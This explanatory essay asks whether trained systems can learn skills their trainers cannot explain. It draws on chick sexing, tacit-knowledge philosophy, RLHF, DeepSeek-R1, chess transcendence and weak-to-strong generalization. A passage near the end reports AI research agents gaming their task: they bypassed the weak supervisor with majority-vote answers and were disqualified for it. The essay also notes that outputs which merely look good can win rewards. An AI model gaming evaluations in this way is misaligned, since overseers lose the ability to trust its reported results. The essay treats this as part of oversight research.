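# Can trained systems learn skills their trainers cannot explain, and can the rules they learn be understood?

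## What is a skill that its teacher cannot explain?

A tacit skill is something one can do reliably without being able to state the rule or the cues behind it. Most people can recognise a friend in a crowd, keep a bicycle upright, or hear that a sentence in their own language is slightly wrong, but can say little about how they do it. Engineers once had to write out the steps of a task before a computer could do it. With machine learning, they can instead supply examples, labels, comparisons or rewards, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until its outputs score well. Whoever supplies those signals is the trainer, who may end up with a system that does something the trainer cannot describe, and sometimes cannot do. It may then be unclear whether the system learned the skill the trainer wanted or something else that scores the same, and whether it contains a rule that people could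 understand. Hatcheries faced a version of this problem with human pupils in the 1930s.

### The chick sexers

Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to stop feeding them as early as possible, but the visible signs of sex, such as the rooster's comb, appear only about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s the Japanese found a way to tell the sexes apart on the first day. They demonstrated it to North American hatcheries in 1934, and schools for sexers opened in Washington and California that year. The sexer holds the chick in one hand, turns out the cloaca (the bird's single rear opening) and spends about half a second looking at a pinhead-sized bump called the bead. Professionals sort around 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy.

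Trainees learned by sorting live chicks, and experts then checked their sorting. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five professionals who had worked full time for an average of 24 years. None remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best. They spent much of the later time learning rare "types" of bead. One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand.

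The sexers could describe part of what they saw, but they could not state a rule that an outsider could use. In the 1987 interviews, they knew they were looking at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Biederman had studied a published set of 18 photographs of chick genitals, on and off, for almost two decades without finding the difference, and nearly all the colleagues he asked had failed too. In the popular version of the story, the sexers could explain nothing at all. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases experts claim to have no idea how they decide, and quotes one sexer's colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

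Biederman and Shiffrar went to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him sort several hundred birds and asked him to circle the critical region in each photograph. Once he had shown them where to look, they found a simple difference and put it into words themselves. The male bead is convex, and the female bead is flat or concave. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the two shapes, he agreed.

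They then tested the rule on 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. Everyone sorted the 18 photographs twice. Sixteen people got no help between attempts. The others spent about a minute reading a sheet that showed where to find the bead and compared the male's to a ball or watermelon and the female's to an upside-down pine tree or something flattish. The five professionals also sorted the photographs.

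| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected score, weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after a minute of instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Uninstructed novices, first attempt | 59.0% | not reported |
| Uninstructed novices, second attempt | 54.1% | not reported |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

After a minute with the instruction sheet, the novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy from picture to picture rose from .21 to .82, which is higher than the .63 between the novices' own scores before and after reading the sheet. This is decent evidence that the professionals were relying on something close to the same contour, whether or not they could describe it. A rise in the novices' accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because it could have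 come from some other cue that also works.

The photographs put the professionals at a disadvantage, so the table doesn't show that novices are better at sexing chicks. T. H. Canfield had published the photographs in 1940 and 1941 to illustrate rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures. They made no errors on the most common types. All five misjudged one female, whose concave bead looks convex from the camera's angle. With a live bird, a sexer can vary the pressure of the thumbs and watch the bead change shape, but this is impossible with a photograph. The sample was also small, with only five professionals and 18 pictures. When Biederman and Shiffrar randomly split the professionals into two groups, the correlation between the groups was only .57.

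The rule also does not make a novice into a professional sexer. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each bird sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone below about 97% accuracy lost money. At the instructed novices' weighted score, a sexer would have owed the hatchery between two and three cents a bird. The remaining accuracy seems to come from the rare types, where the simple contour is hard to see and the sexer has to know the particular configuration. Sexers also have to learn to handle the birds, which no instruction sheet teaches. The experiment shows that a large part of one famous "inexplicable" skill had a short explanation that sexers had not put together, but it does not show whether the rest has one.

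Horsey argues that chick sexers use separate cues that introspection does not reach, rather than taking in the chick's rear end as an indivisible whole. The evidence comes from research on reading. Skilled readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance, yet when experimenters asked "Is it a flower?" and displayed the word "rows", people often answered yes, so they must have been converting letters to sounds without noticing. Horsey adds that this kind of unconscious learning seems to need both repeated exposure and attention to the right place, and nothing draws a farmer's attention to a bump the size of a pinhead. That would explain why the skill is so hard to pick up unaided, and it fits the 1987 result well, since the instruction sheet was largely about where to look. But this is an argument by analogy, and one detail is hard to reconcile with the interviews. Horsey writes that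 chick-sexing courses explicitly point out the diagnostic cues, while none of the five professionals, one of whom had been through a sexing school, remembered any pictures.

Birdwatchers have a similar skill, identifying a distant bird by its overall look, which they call its "jizz". They also tend to want a second, objective check, because jizz can mislead. Horsey repeats a story about a crowd that gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it landed close by, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail.

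### Unstated and unstatable

The usual name for this kind of knowledge, tacit knowledge, comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the observation that people know some things they cannot tell. A cyclist may have no idea how cycling works, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride. A witness can pick out a face from thousands, even though any description they could give would fit millions of people. The British police of the time helped witnesses build a composite picture from a file of 550 facial characteristics, but the picture was still only one clue among others. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* opens by quoting Polanyi's later and better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell".

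Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A person attends to the face and relies on the features, which they know only through the face they form. Concentrating on the features one by one disrupts recognition, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Polanyi also considers the objection that a skill can be told after all if motion studies can identify its muscular acts. He replies that the cyclist could ride before anyone did the study, and could not explain how at that time. Finding the rule later does not show that the skilled person could put it into words earlier. By that standard, the sexers' knowledge was tacit in 1934 and, for most of them, still tacit in 1987, even though two psychologists could by then write a good part of it on one sheet of paper.

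Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had come at the matter from the other side. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacks the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting some true propositions and then applying them. Imagine a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to use it. Giving him a further maxim about when to apply the others only moves the difficulty along, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end. Knowing how to do something therefore cannot consist in knowing that certain things are true. (Philosophers still dispute the argument, and some defend the view Ryle attacked.)

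Yet Ryle held that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Comparing his view with Polanyi's separates three questions that people easily confuse: whether the performer can state the rule, whether anyone can, and whether knowing the stated rule would give you the skill. Chick sexers can state their rule only in fragments, others can state it in large part, and knowing it gives a learner some of the skill. All three questions have to be asked again for a trained machine, and even if the machine cannot state its rule, someone else may be able to.

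### Why programmers could not simply ask the experts

For a while, the leading way to build expert machines was to interview experts and write down their rules. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford called this knowledge engineering. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one of its successes, PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests using 55 if-then rules. Under one rule, there is strong evidence of emphysema when a patient has at least mild airway obstruction, at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume above set thresholds. No medical textbook contained these rules. Engineers drew them out of one specialist by going through 100 chosen cases, adding rules, running the program and showing him its mistakes, which sometimes surprised or frustrated him. The process took under 50 hours of his time. On 150 new cases,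 the program agreed with expert diagnoses between roughly 90% and 100% of the time.

Feigenbaum identified the obstacle when he wrote that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." He thought a patient second person could draw the knowledge out case by case, and PUFF gives his view some support. But the process was slow and someone had to repeat it for every new specialty, a problem the field came to call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

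PUFF also had the advantage that its inputs were named measurements from an instrument, plus a few facts such as the patient's smoking history, so the expert's reasoning started after the perceiving was done. But a programmer who has the 1987 rule for sexing chicks still needs code that finds the bead in a photograph and decides whether it is convex, under varying light and from varying angles. No sexer can dictate that part, because people do it without knowing how. According to an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Polanyi's remark is a common summary of the main stumbling block for early AI, especially in perception, and machines came to recognise faces and voices only once there were plenty of labelled examples to learn from. The column also criticises the field for then overcorrecting and discarding explicit knowledge where people do have it. Its example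 is a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple and known.

### What a neural network is, and what training does to it

Most systems that learn from examples today are neural networks, which are long calculations with many adjustable numbers. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by its own weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs a single number called its activation. In a common design, the activation is the sum itself, or zero if the sum is negative. Suppose a neuron receives 0.8 and 0.3, its weights are 2 and −1, and its constant is −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5, so the activation is 0.8.

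Engineers arrange neurons in layers. The first layer takes in the raw input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a chick, and each later layer takes in activations from earlier ones. The last layer produces the answer, perhaps one number for "male" and one for "female". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have more elaborate layers made of the same parts, with billions of weights.

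A new network starts with more or less random weights and gives useless answers. Training requires scoring those answers. Suppose the neuron above produced 0.8 when it should have produced 1. A common measure of error is the square of the gap, here 0.04. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 would lift the output to 0.88 and cut the error to about 0.014. Raising the second from −1 to −0.9 would lift the output only to 0.83 and cut the error to about 0.029. So both weights should increase, the first by more. Calculus gives the direction and relative size of the change for every weight in the network at once. The training program adjusts the weights slightly in this way, moves on to the next batch of examples, and repeats the process a very large number of times.

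Nobody enters the rule into a chick-sexing network. Its trainer supplies photographs, each marked "male" or "female", and never mentions beads or convexity. If the trained network does rely on convexity, none of its many weights is labelled "convexity".

The mathematician Alan Turing expected something like this before any machine could show it. In the last part of the paper that proposed his imitation game, Turing (1950) suggested building a simple "child" machine and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

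Turing also wrote, in the same pages, that learning can be regarded as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher "or some other criterion", and that there are probably very many satisfactory solutions. If so, a good score shows only that training has found one of them. That solution may be the skill the trainer had in mind, or it may be a shortcut, meaning a cue or strategy that earns good scores in training without being that skill. Most novices in the chick experiment apparently used a shortcut before anyone instructed them, taking a prominent bead to mean a male. This rule is right often enough to beat guessing, but it fails on males with small beads and on females with large concave ones.

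### Three positions a trainer can be in

A trainer's options depend on how much of the skill the trainer has. Among trainers who cannot explain a skill, those who can perform it are in the easiest position. A professional chick sexer could label photographs, and the labels would carry the skill into the training data without anyone having to state a rule. The sexer could also check any answer by doing the task again. *Using Machine Vision to Realize Semi-Automatic Sex Recognition of Chicks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 90.83% accuracy from video of the cloaca, the same evidence that human sexers use. However, a system that copies a person's labels has no way to distinguish that person's mistakes from the skill.

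Other trainers can only judge the result. Many people who could never write a good joke can recognise one. Such a trainer can't supply a correct answer, only feedback on how good an output was, which doesn't include how to produce a better one. Turing pointed out that if a teacher has only rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed, roughly, the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" was a blow. Modern trainers get round this limit partly by starting with systems that have already learned a great deal from text, and partly by collecting very many judgements. These are often comparisons between two outputs, which a statistical model then converts into a score. But an output that only looks good to the judge earns the same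 reward as one that is good.

In the hardest case, the trainer cannot even judge whether an answer is right. Answers then have to be checked against an outcome label from the world, such as a medical record, the result of a finished game or the verdict of a proof-checking program. The old sexers already got such labels by cutting open the birds they disagreed about and looking at the sex organs.

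In *Facial Chick Sexing*, Veganzones Rodriguez, Phan and colleagues (2024) used labels of this sort to train a system to sex day-old chicks from their faces, which look alike to people and which human sexers do not use. A poultry company gave them 400 chicks of known sex. They filmed each bird from three angles and kept the clear frontal views, which left 5,727 images of 353 birds. Poultry and computer-vision experts helped mark the eyes and beaks, but nobody had to judge sex from a face to produce the labels. The final system was right 81.89% of the time. Always answering "female" would be right on about 57% of the images, so the network was apparently using some cue to sex in them. It was still much less accurate than a professional who examines the chick's vent.

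A sexer can check a machine's reading of a chick's bead by looking at the bead, but nobody can yet check a reading of a chick's face this way. The facial system's trainers can find its errors by comparing its answers with the birds' known sex. When an answer is correct, however, they cannot tell by looking whether the system used a real difference between male and female faces or an accidental difference in how they filmed the males and females.

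## How can feedback teach what the trainer cannot do?

A trainer who cannot do a task has no right answers for the training program to compare outputs with, but training can still work if the outputs can be scored. Because the program ran the whole calculation behind each output, it can work out how every weight affected the chance of producing that output. It can then adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs a little more likely next time and low-scoring ones a little less likely.

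Training on scores is usually called reinforcement learning. The system makes several attempts at a task, with some randomness so that they differ. Each attempt gets a score from a person, a program or the result of a game. The training program then adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to state a rule or produce a good answer. But the system must sometimes make a better attempt than usual, and that attempt must get a higher score.

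A system can therefore become better at a task than its trainer. This can happen because the trainer is better at judging the task than doing it, because the feedback comes from outcomes rather than the trainer's judgment, because the mistakes of many trainers cancel out, or because the system already had most of the skill before the feedback began.

### Judging is easier than doing

Almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though few people can do one and nobody can say offhand what forces a one-legged robot would have to apply at its joints. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built a training method on such judgments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour,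 the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

Nine hundred judgements are far too few to score every attempt, since systems like this can need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The researchers therefore used the comparisons to train a second network, now usually known as a reward model, to predict which clip a person would prefer. It gives each clip a score r and turns two scores into a probability:

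P(A preferred to B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here exp(r) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power r. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way.

The loss for one comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the clip the person chose. Suppose the model scores clip A at 0.2 and clip B at 0.5. It predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1.22 / (1.22 + 1.65), or 0.43. The person chooses A, so the loss is 0.85. Differentiating the loss gives a correction of 1 − 0.43 = 0.57, upwards for A and downwards for B. With a step size of 1, A's score rises to 0.77 and B's falls to −0.07. The predicted probability of choosing A is now 0.70, and the loss has fallen to 0.36.

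In the real system, the program changes the reward model's weights, not the scores directly, so one comparison also moves the scores of similar clips. The reward model can therefore use an hour of human judgement to grade a great deal of practice that nobody watched. People sometimes choose the wrong clip, even when the other is obviously better. The researchers allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability that a person will prefer a given clip never exceeds 95%.

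They also tried the method on tasks with a built-in score, which they hid from the system. On simulated-robot tasks, the system needed only 700 comparisons to do nearly as well as one trained on the real score. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the system trained on human feedback did better than one standard method trained on the game's own score, because people gave credit for getting closer to the cars ahead, whereas random play rarely overtakes one. In Qbert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

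The judging has to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on early, clumsy play and captured only part of the true score. A system trained this way on Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

### The world supplies the label

An answer that no person can judge may still be checked with an answer key, a set of software tests or the result of a game. The best-known published case for language models is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the simpler one, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, starting from a model that had not been separately trained on worked solutions or human preferences. It rewarded the model equally for giving a correct final answer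 and for placing its reasoning between the required markers, but did not score the reasoning itself.

DeepSeek deliberately left out human-written solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model. It also did not use a learned reward model for these problems, because it had seen large-scale training exploit the weaknesses of such models.

For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 attempts. The training program compared each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group:

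advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If we count only the reward for correctness, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program then makes everything in the right attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

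Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made more than five million attempts at questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's. The model's responses also became much longer as it began to check its work and try alternatives, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the main model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and later rounds of training on preferences, so R1-Zero is clearer evidence of what answer-checking can do.

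#### Does such training add anything new?

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. This has led to a dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones more dependable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared trained models with their base models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models solved more when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and stays within its bounds.

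A base model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90%, anyone who tries the problem once before and once after training will probably think the model has gained a new ability, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally.

Several studies from 2026 support this view for ordinary training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Longer training did improve reasoning modestly, but much more of the gain came from putting answers in a suitable format.

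*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from, using physics and mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from finishing more often, since a model that reaches the length limit before answering scores zero. The trained models were also right more often on problems where the starting model already finished. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets, after subtracting the starting model's corresponding advantage on problems the trained model always got wrong. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these wins held up. However, all 20 models were trained from ones that could already reason at length, so training may have had less to add.

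But there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can also produce new strategies, from a setting where researchers could inspect every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a small grammar of symbols that expand into strings, such as b into dff. They trained a model from scratch on single rewriting steps, then gave it long strings and rewarded it only for ending on the symbol from which each string had grown. Many strings were too long to reduce one step at a time within the output limit. After long training, the model began to merge steps, which it had never seen in its earlier training. For example, if ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, it would rewrite bae directly as a. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved only 17.5% of 80 held-out problems even with 1,024 attempts at each, and none in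 the two hardest groups. Afterwards it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small public language model, to simplify logic circuits.

They also compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method that discards the failures and trains the model to imitate its successes. Imitation improved faster at first and then stalled, because it copied invalid steps in successful attempts. The advantage formula explains why reinforcement learning did better. In the earlier example of 16 attempts with 4 successes, imitation would have reinforced any step that appeared in a success, while reinforcement learning also counts the failures. A useful step that appears in 3 successes and 3 failures gets a total push of 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5. A bogus step that appears in 1 success and 9 failures gets 1.73 − 9 ×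 0.58, or about −3.5.

A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, suggests that the outcome of training depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. Training makes the model more reliable at tasks it can mostly do, may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence, and does not help where it never succeeds. This seems to fit both sets of results, although the 2026 experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The trainer did not have to supply the solution, whether it was new to the model or one the model already produced on rare occasions.

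Games show more clearly how feedback can produce creative solutions. When a system plays against itself, one side usually wins, so there is nearly always something to reinforce. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of such systems surprising them, including one about the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Go players learn to place a move called a shoulder hit on the third or fourth line from the edge. In the second game, AlphaGo played one on the fifth line, and some players thought its operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be excellent. David Silver, who worked on the program, describes self-play as trying variations, keeping whatever works and building on it, millions of times.

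### Independent errors cancel

Trainers can also be collectively better than any one of them. Suppose that several people label the same photograph, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With three people, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8% in all. With 101 people, the sum runs over every possible majority:

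P(majority right) = sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. On average, about 61 of the 101 people will be right, give or take 5, so the right answer loses the vote only about 2% of the time.

The majority's high accuracy depends on the labellers making their errors independently. Suppose instead that one photograph in five has a feature that fools everybody, and that on the rest each person is independently right 75% of the time. Each labeller is still right on 60% of the photographs overall (0.8 × 0.75). The majority of 101 is now right on almost all of the fair photographs and none of the misleading ones, which comes to 80%, and adding another thousand labellers would not improve that figure.

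A network trained to imitate labels from many people learns roughly how often they give each answer for a given kind of input. Choosing its most probable answer then amounts to taking a majority vote, without anyone having to organise one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained three networks to predict the next move in online games, giving them only the text of the moves and the result. They trained one on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and the third on players up to 1500. Users of such a network can set its "temperature", which controls how often it picks something other than its top choice. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move about as often as the players in its data did, including blunders. Near zero, it always plays the move it rates most likely. At that setting, the networks trained on players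 up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

Low temperature is essential to the effect. In a mathematical model, the researchers proved that a network which only reproduces the players' mixture of moves cannot beat the best player. The model assumes that every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. In real games, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and most of the benefit came in a few positions. That fits the idea that weak players often choose sensible moves but blunder at different moments.

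The network trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers' explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They did find less variety in the stronger players' moves, but they could measure it only in positions that came up often, and three networks are weak evidence of a pattern. They also wrote that their results give no evidence of solutions a human expert could not have devised. The chess result is therefore a much weaker case of surpassing the teacher than AlphaGo.

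In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used made-up facts about fictional people and places, so that the model could not have seen them before. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This works because about 20 experts agree on the right answer to each question, while the other 80 give many different wrong answers.

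Real people often make the same errors, because non-experts tend to share misconceptions about a subject, as Abreu and colleagues point out. A model can still do better than any single source if people write mostly about what they know, since lawyers, for example, then write more of the text about law. It may also combine facts that no one person knew all of. If one source gives the town where a person was born and another gives the country that town is in, a model may be able to work out the person's country of birth, even though neither source states it.

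### Weak labels bring out what a strong model already knows

Since a large language model has already learned a great deal from text, the labels for a particular task may serve mainly to indicate which of its existing abilities the trainer wants, and mediocre labels can be good enough for that. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on true labels. Their measure was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

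PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The student is the large model trained on weak labels, and the ceiling is the same model's accuracy when trained on true labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5, whereas a student that only copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0.

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student typically recovered only about 25%. Adding a term to the loss that rewarded the student for favoring its own confident answers over the supervisor's raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, although training a series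 of intermediate models helped. The worst results came from predicting which chatbot responses people would prefer, a task similar to that of the reward model in the backflip experiment. Students there usually recovered around 10% of the gap.

Burns and colleagues also found that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell during training as it fitted the weak labels more closely. With unlimited weak labels and enough training, a student should in principle copy its supervisor exactly. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, perhaps because a small model's errors are hard for a large one to imitate.

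The experiment may make the problem look easier than it is. The large models were trained on text by people who could already do these tasks well, so the desired skill was probably easy to draw out. A skill beyond any human would not have appeared in that text in the same way. Future models may also predict very well what a human would say, which would make human errors easier for them to copy than a small network's errors.

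By 2026 researchers had closed most of the gap in some settings. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.78, asked the strong model for its own opinion in several wordings, used the answers to estimate which weak labels were likely to be wrong, and corrected those labels before training.

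According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where the latter was about twice the human baseline. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system produced no significant improvement. The agents also looked for ways around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it used that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

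The 0.97 also needs some care because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time, and calculating a PGR requires the true labels. The winning method trained its student on weak labels, but the agents found that method using feedback based on the true labels. A trainer who cannot judge the answers has no such feedback, and can only hope that a method developed on checkable tasks will also work on tasks they cannot check.

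### Mistakes that run through all the feedback

Random mistakes in feedback mostly cancel out in training, but systematic ones do not, because nothing in the feedback distinguishes them from the task. If a thousand people labelled photographs of chicks with the novices' prominent-bead shortcut, a network trained on their labels would learn the shortcut and score very well on any test that used more of their labels.

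Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, formalize this for a simple class of students. Each supervisor's label is the truth plus an error. If the truth were higher by some amount and every supervisor's error were lower by the same amount, the labels would not change. Comparing supervisors therefore reveals where they differ but not what they all get wrong. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical labels in which a student learning from the same supervisor becomes more accurate than the supervisor in one and less accurate in the other. A trainer cannot tell which situation they are in, however much unlabelled data they have.

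A student inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest, so a network given only the shape of the bead cannot copy mistakes that depend on feather colour. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

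More labels do not necessarily help either. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that have learned a misleading pattern, such as cows appearing mostly on grass and camels on sand. In the paper's mathematical model, a student with enough labels always outperforms such a supervisor if cases that break the pattern are equally common in both of their training data. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels. In the paper's experiments, it helped to retrain the student on the examples where it was most confident. But *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong weak labels can destabilise training when conditions change.

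The same limit applies to the other routes. In the backflip experiment, if every judge preferred a movement that only looked right from the camera's angle, the reward model would learn to prefer it too. An answer key is more reliable, but it checks only the answer. In the grammar experiment, an invalid step that led to the right symbol earned the full reward. To test how far a language model's final answer depended on its written reasoning, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut the reasoning short and checked whether the answer changed. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure that the answer depended on the reasoning.

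A set of clean labels, without the shared mistake, helps. In Li and Cai's setting, the number needed to choose well among supervisors depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on how complicated the student is, so a fairly small set may be enough.

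## What have systems learned this way, and was it the intended skill?

Eye doctors have examined the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s, but until about 2017 they did not know that a photograph of it could reveal the patient's sex. No doctor could have labelled the photographs by eye, but the patients' records already listed their sex.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

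The result came from a Google study of signs of heart-disease risk, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017). The researchers used photographs from 284,335 patients to train networks to predict several facts about each patient from the image alone. About a sixth of the patients had volunteered for the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the rest had used EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. In the British test group, the networks' age estimates were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 for guessing the average age every time. For sex, the networks reached an AUC of 0.97 on both 12,026 new British patients and 999 new EyePACS patients.

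The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a system ranks cases. If the network gives each photograph a score for "female", the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting half. Suppose three women score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two men score 0.6 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in five of the six possible woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

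Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on the cutoff chosen. If every score above 0.5 counts as female, this network is right about three of the five people, but with a cutoff of 0.3 it is right about four. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly reports Google's AUC of 0.97 as an accuracy of 97%. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% with the cutoff midway between the two averages.

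By 2020 the result was famous but somewhat suspect. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) complained that nobody had replicated it and that Google had not shared the network. Their colleagues had been guessing which cue the network used. One guess was traces of mascara, but most were anatomical, such as the distance between landmarks or the geometry of the blood vessels.

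Dieck and colleagues trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs, reached 82.9% accuracy and put the network online. They also tested one of the proposed explanations. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern among the light-sensing cells. People with Turner syndrome have a single X, so a network that relied on this pattern should not classify them as female. The network classified 33 of 36 such cases as female, which is good evidence against the chromosome explanation, but the test doesn't show whether the network relied on mascara.

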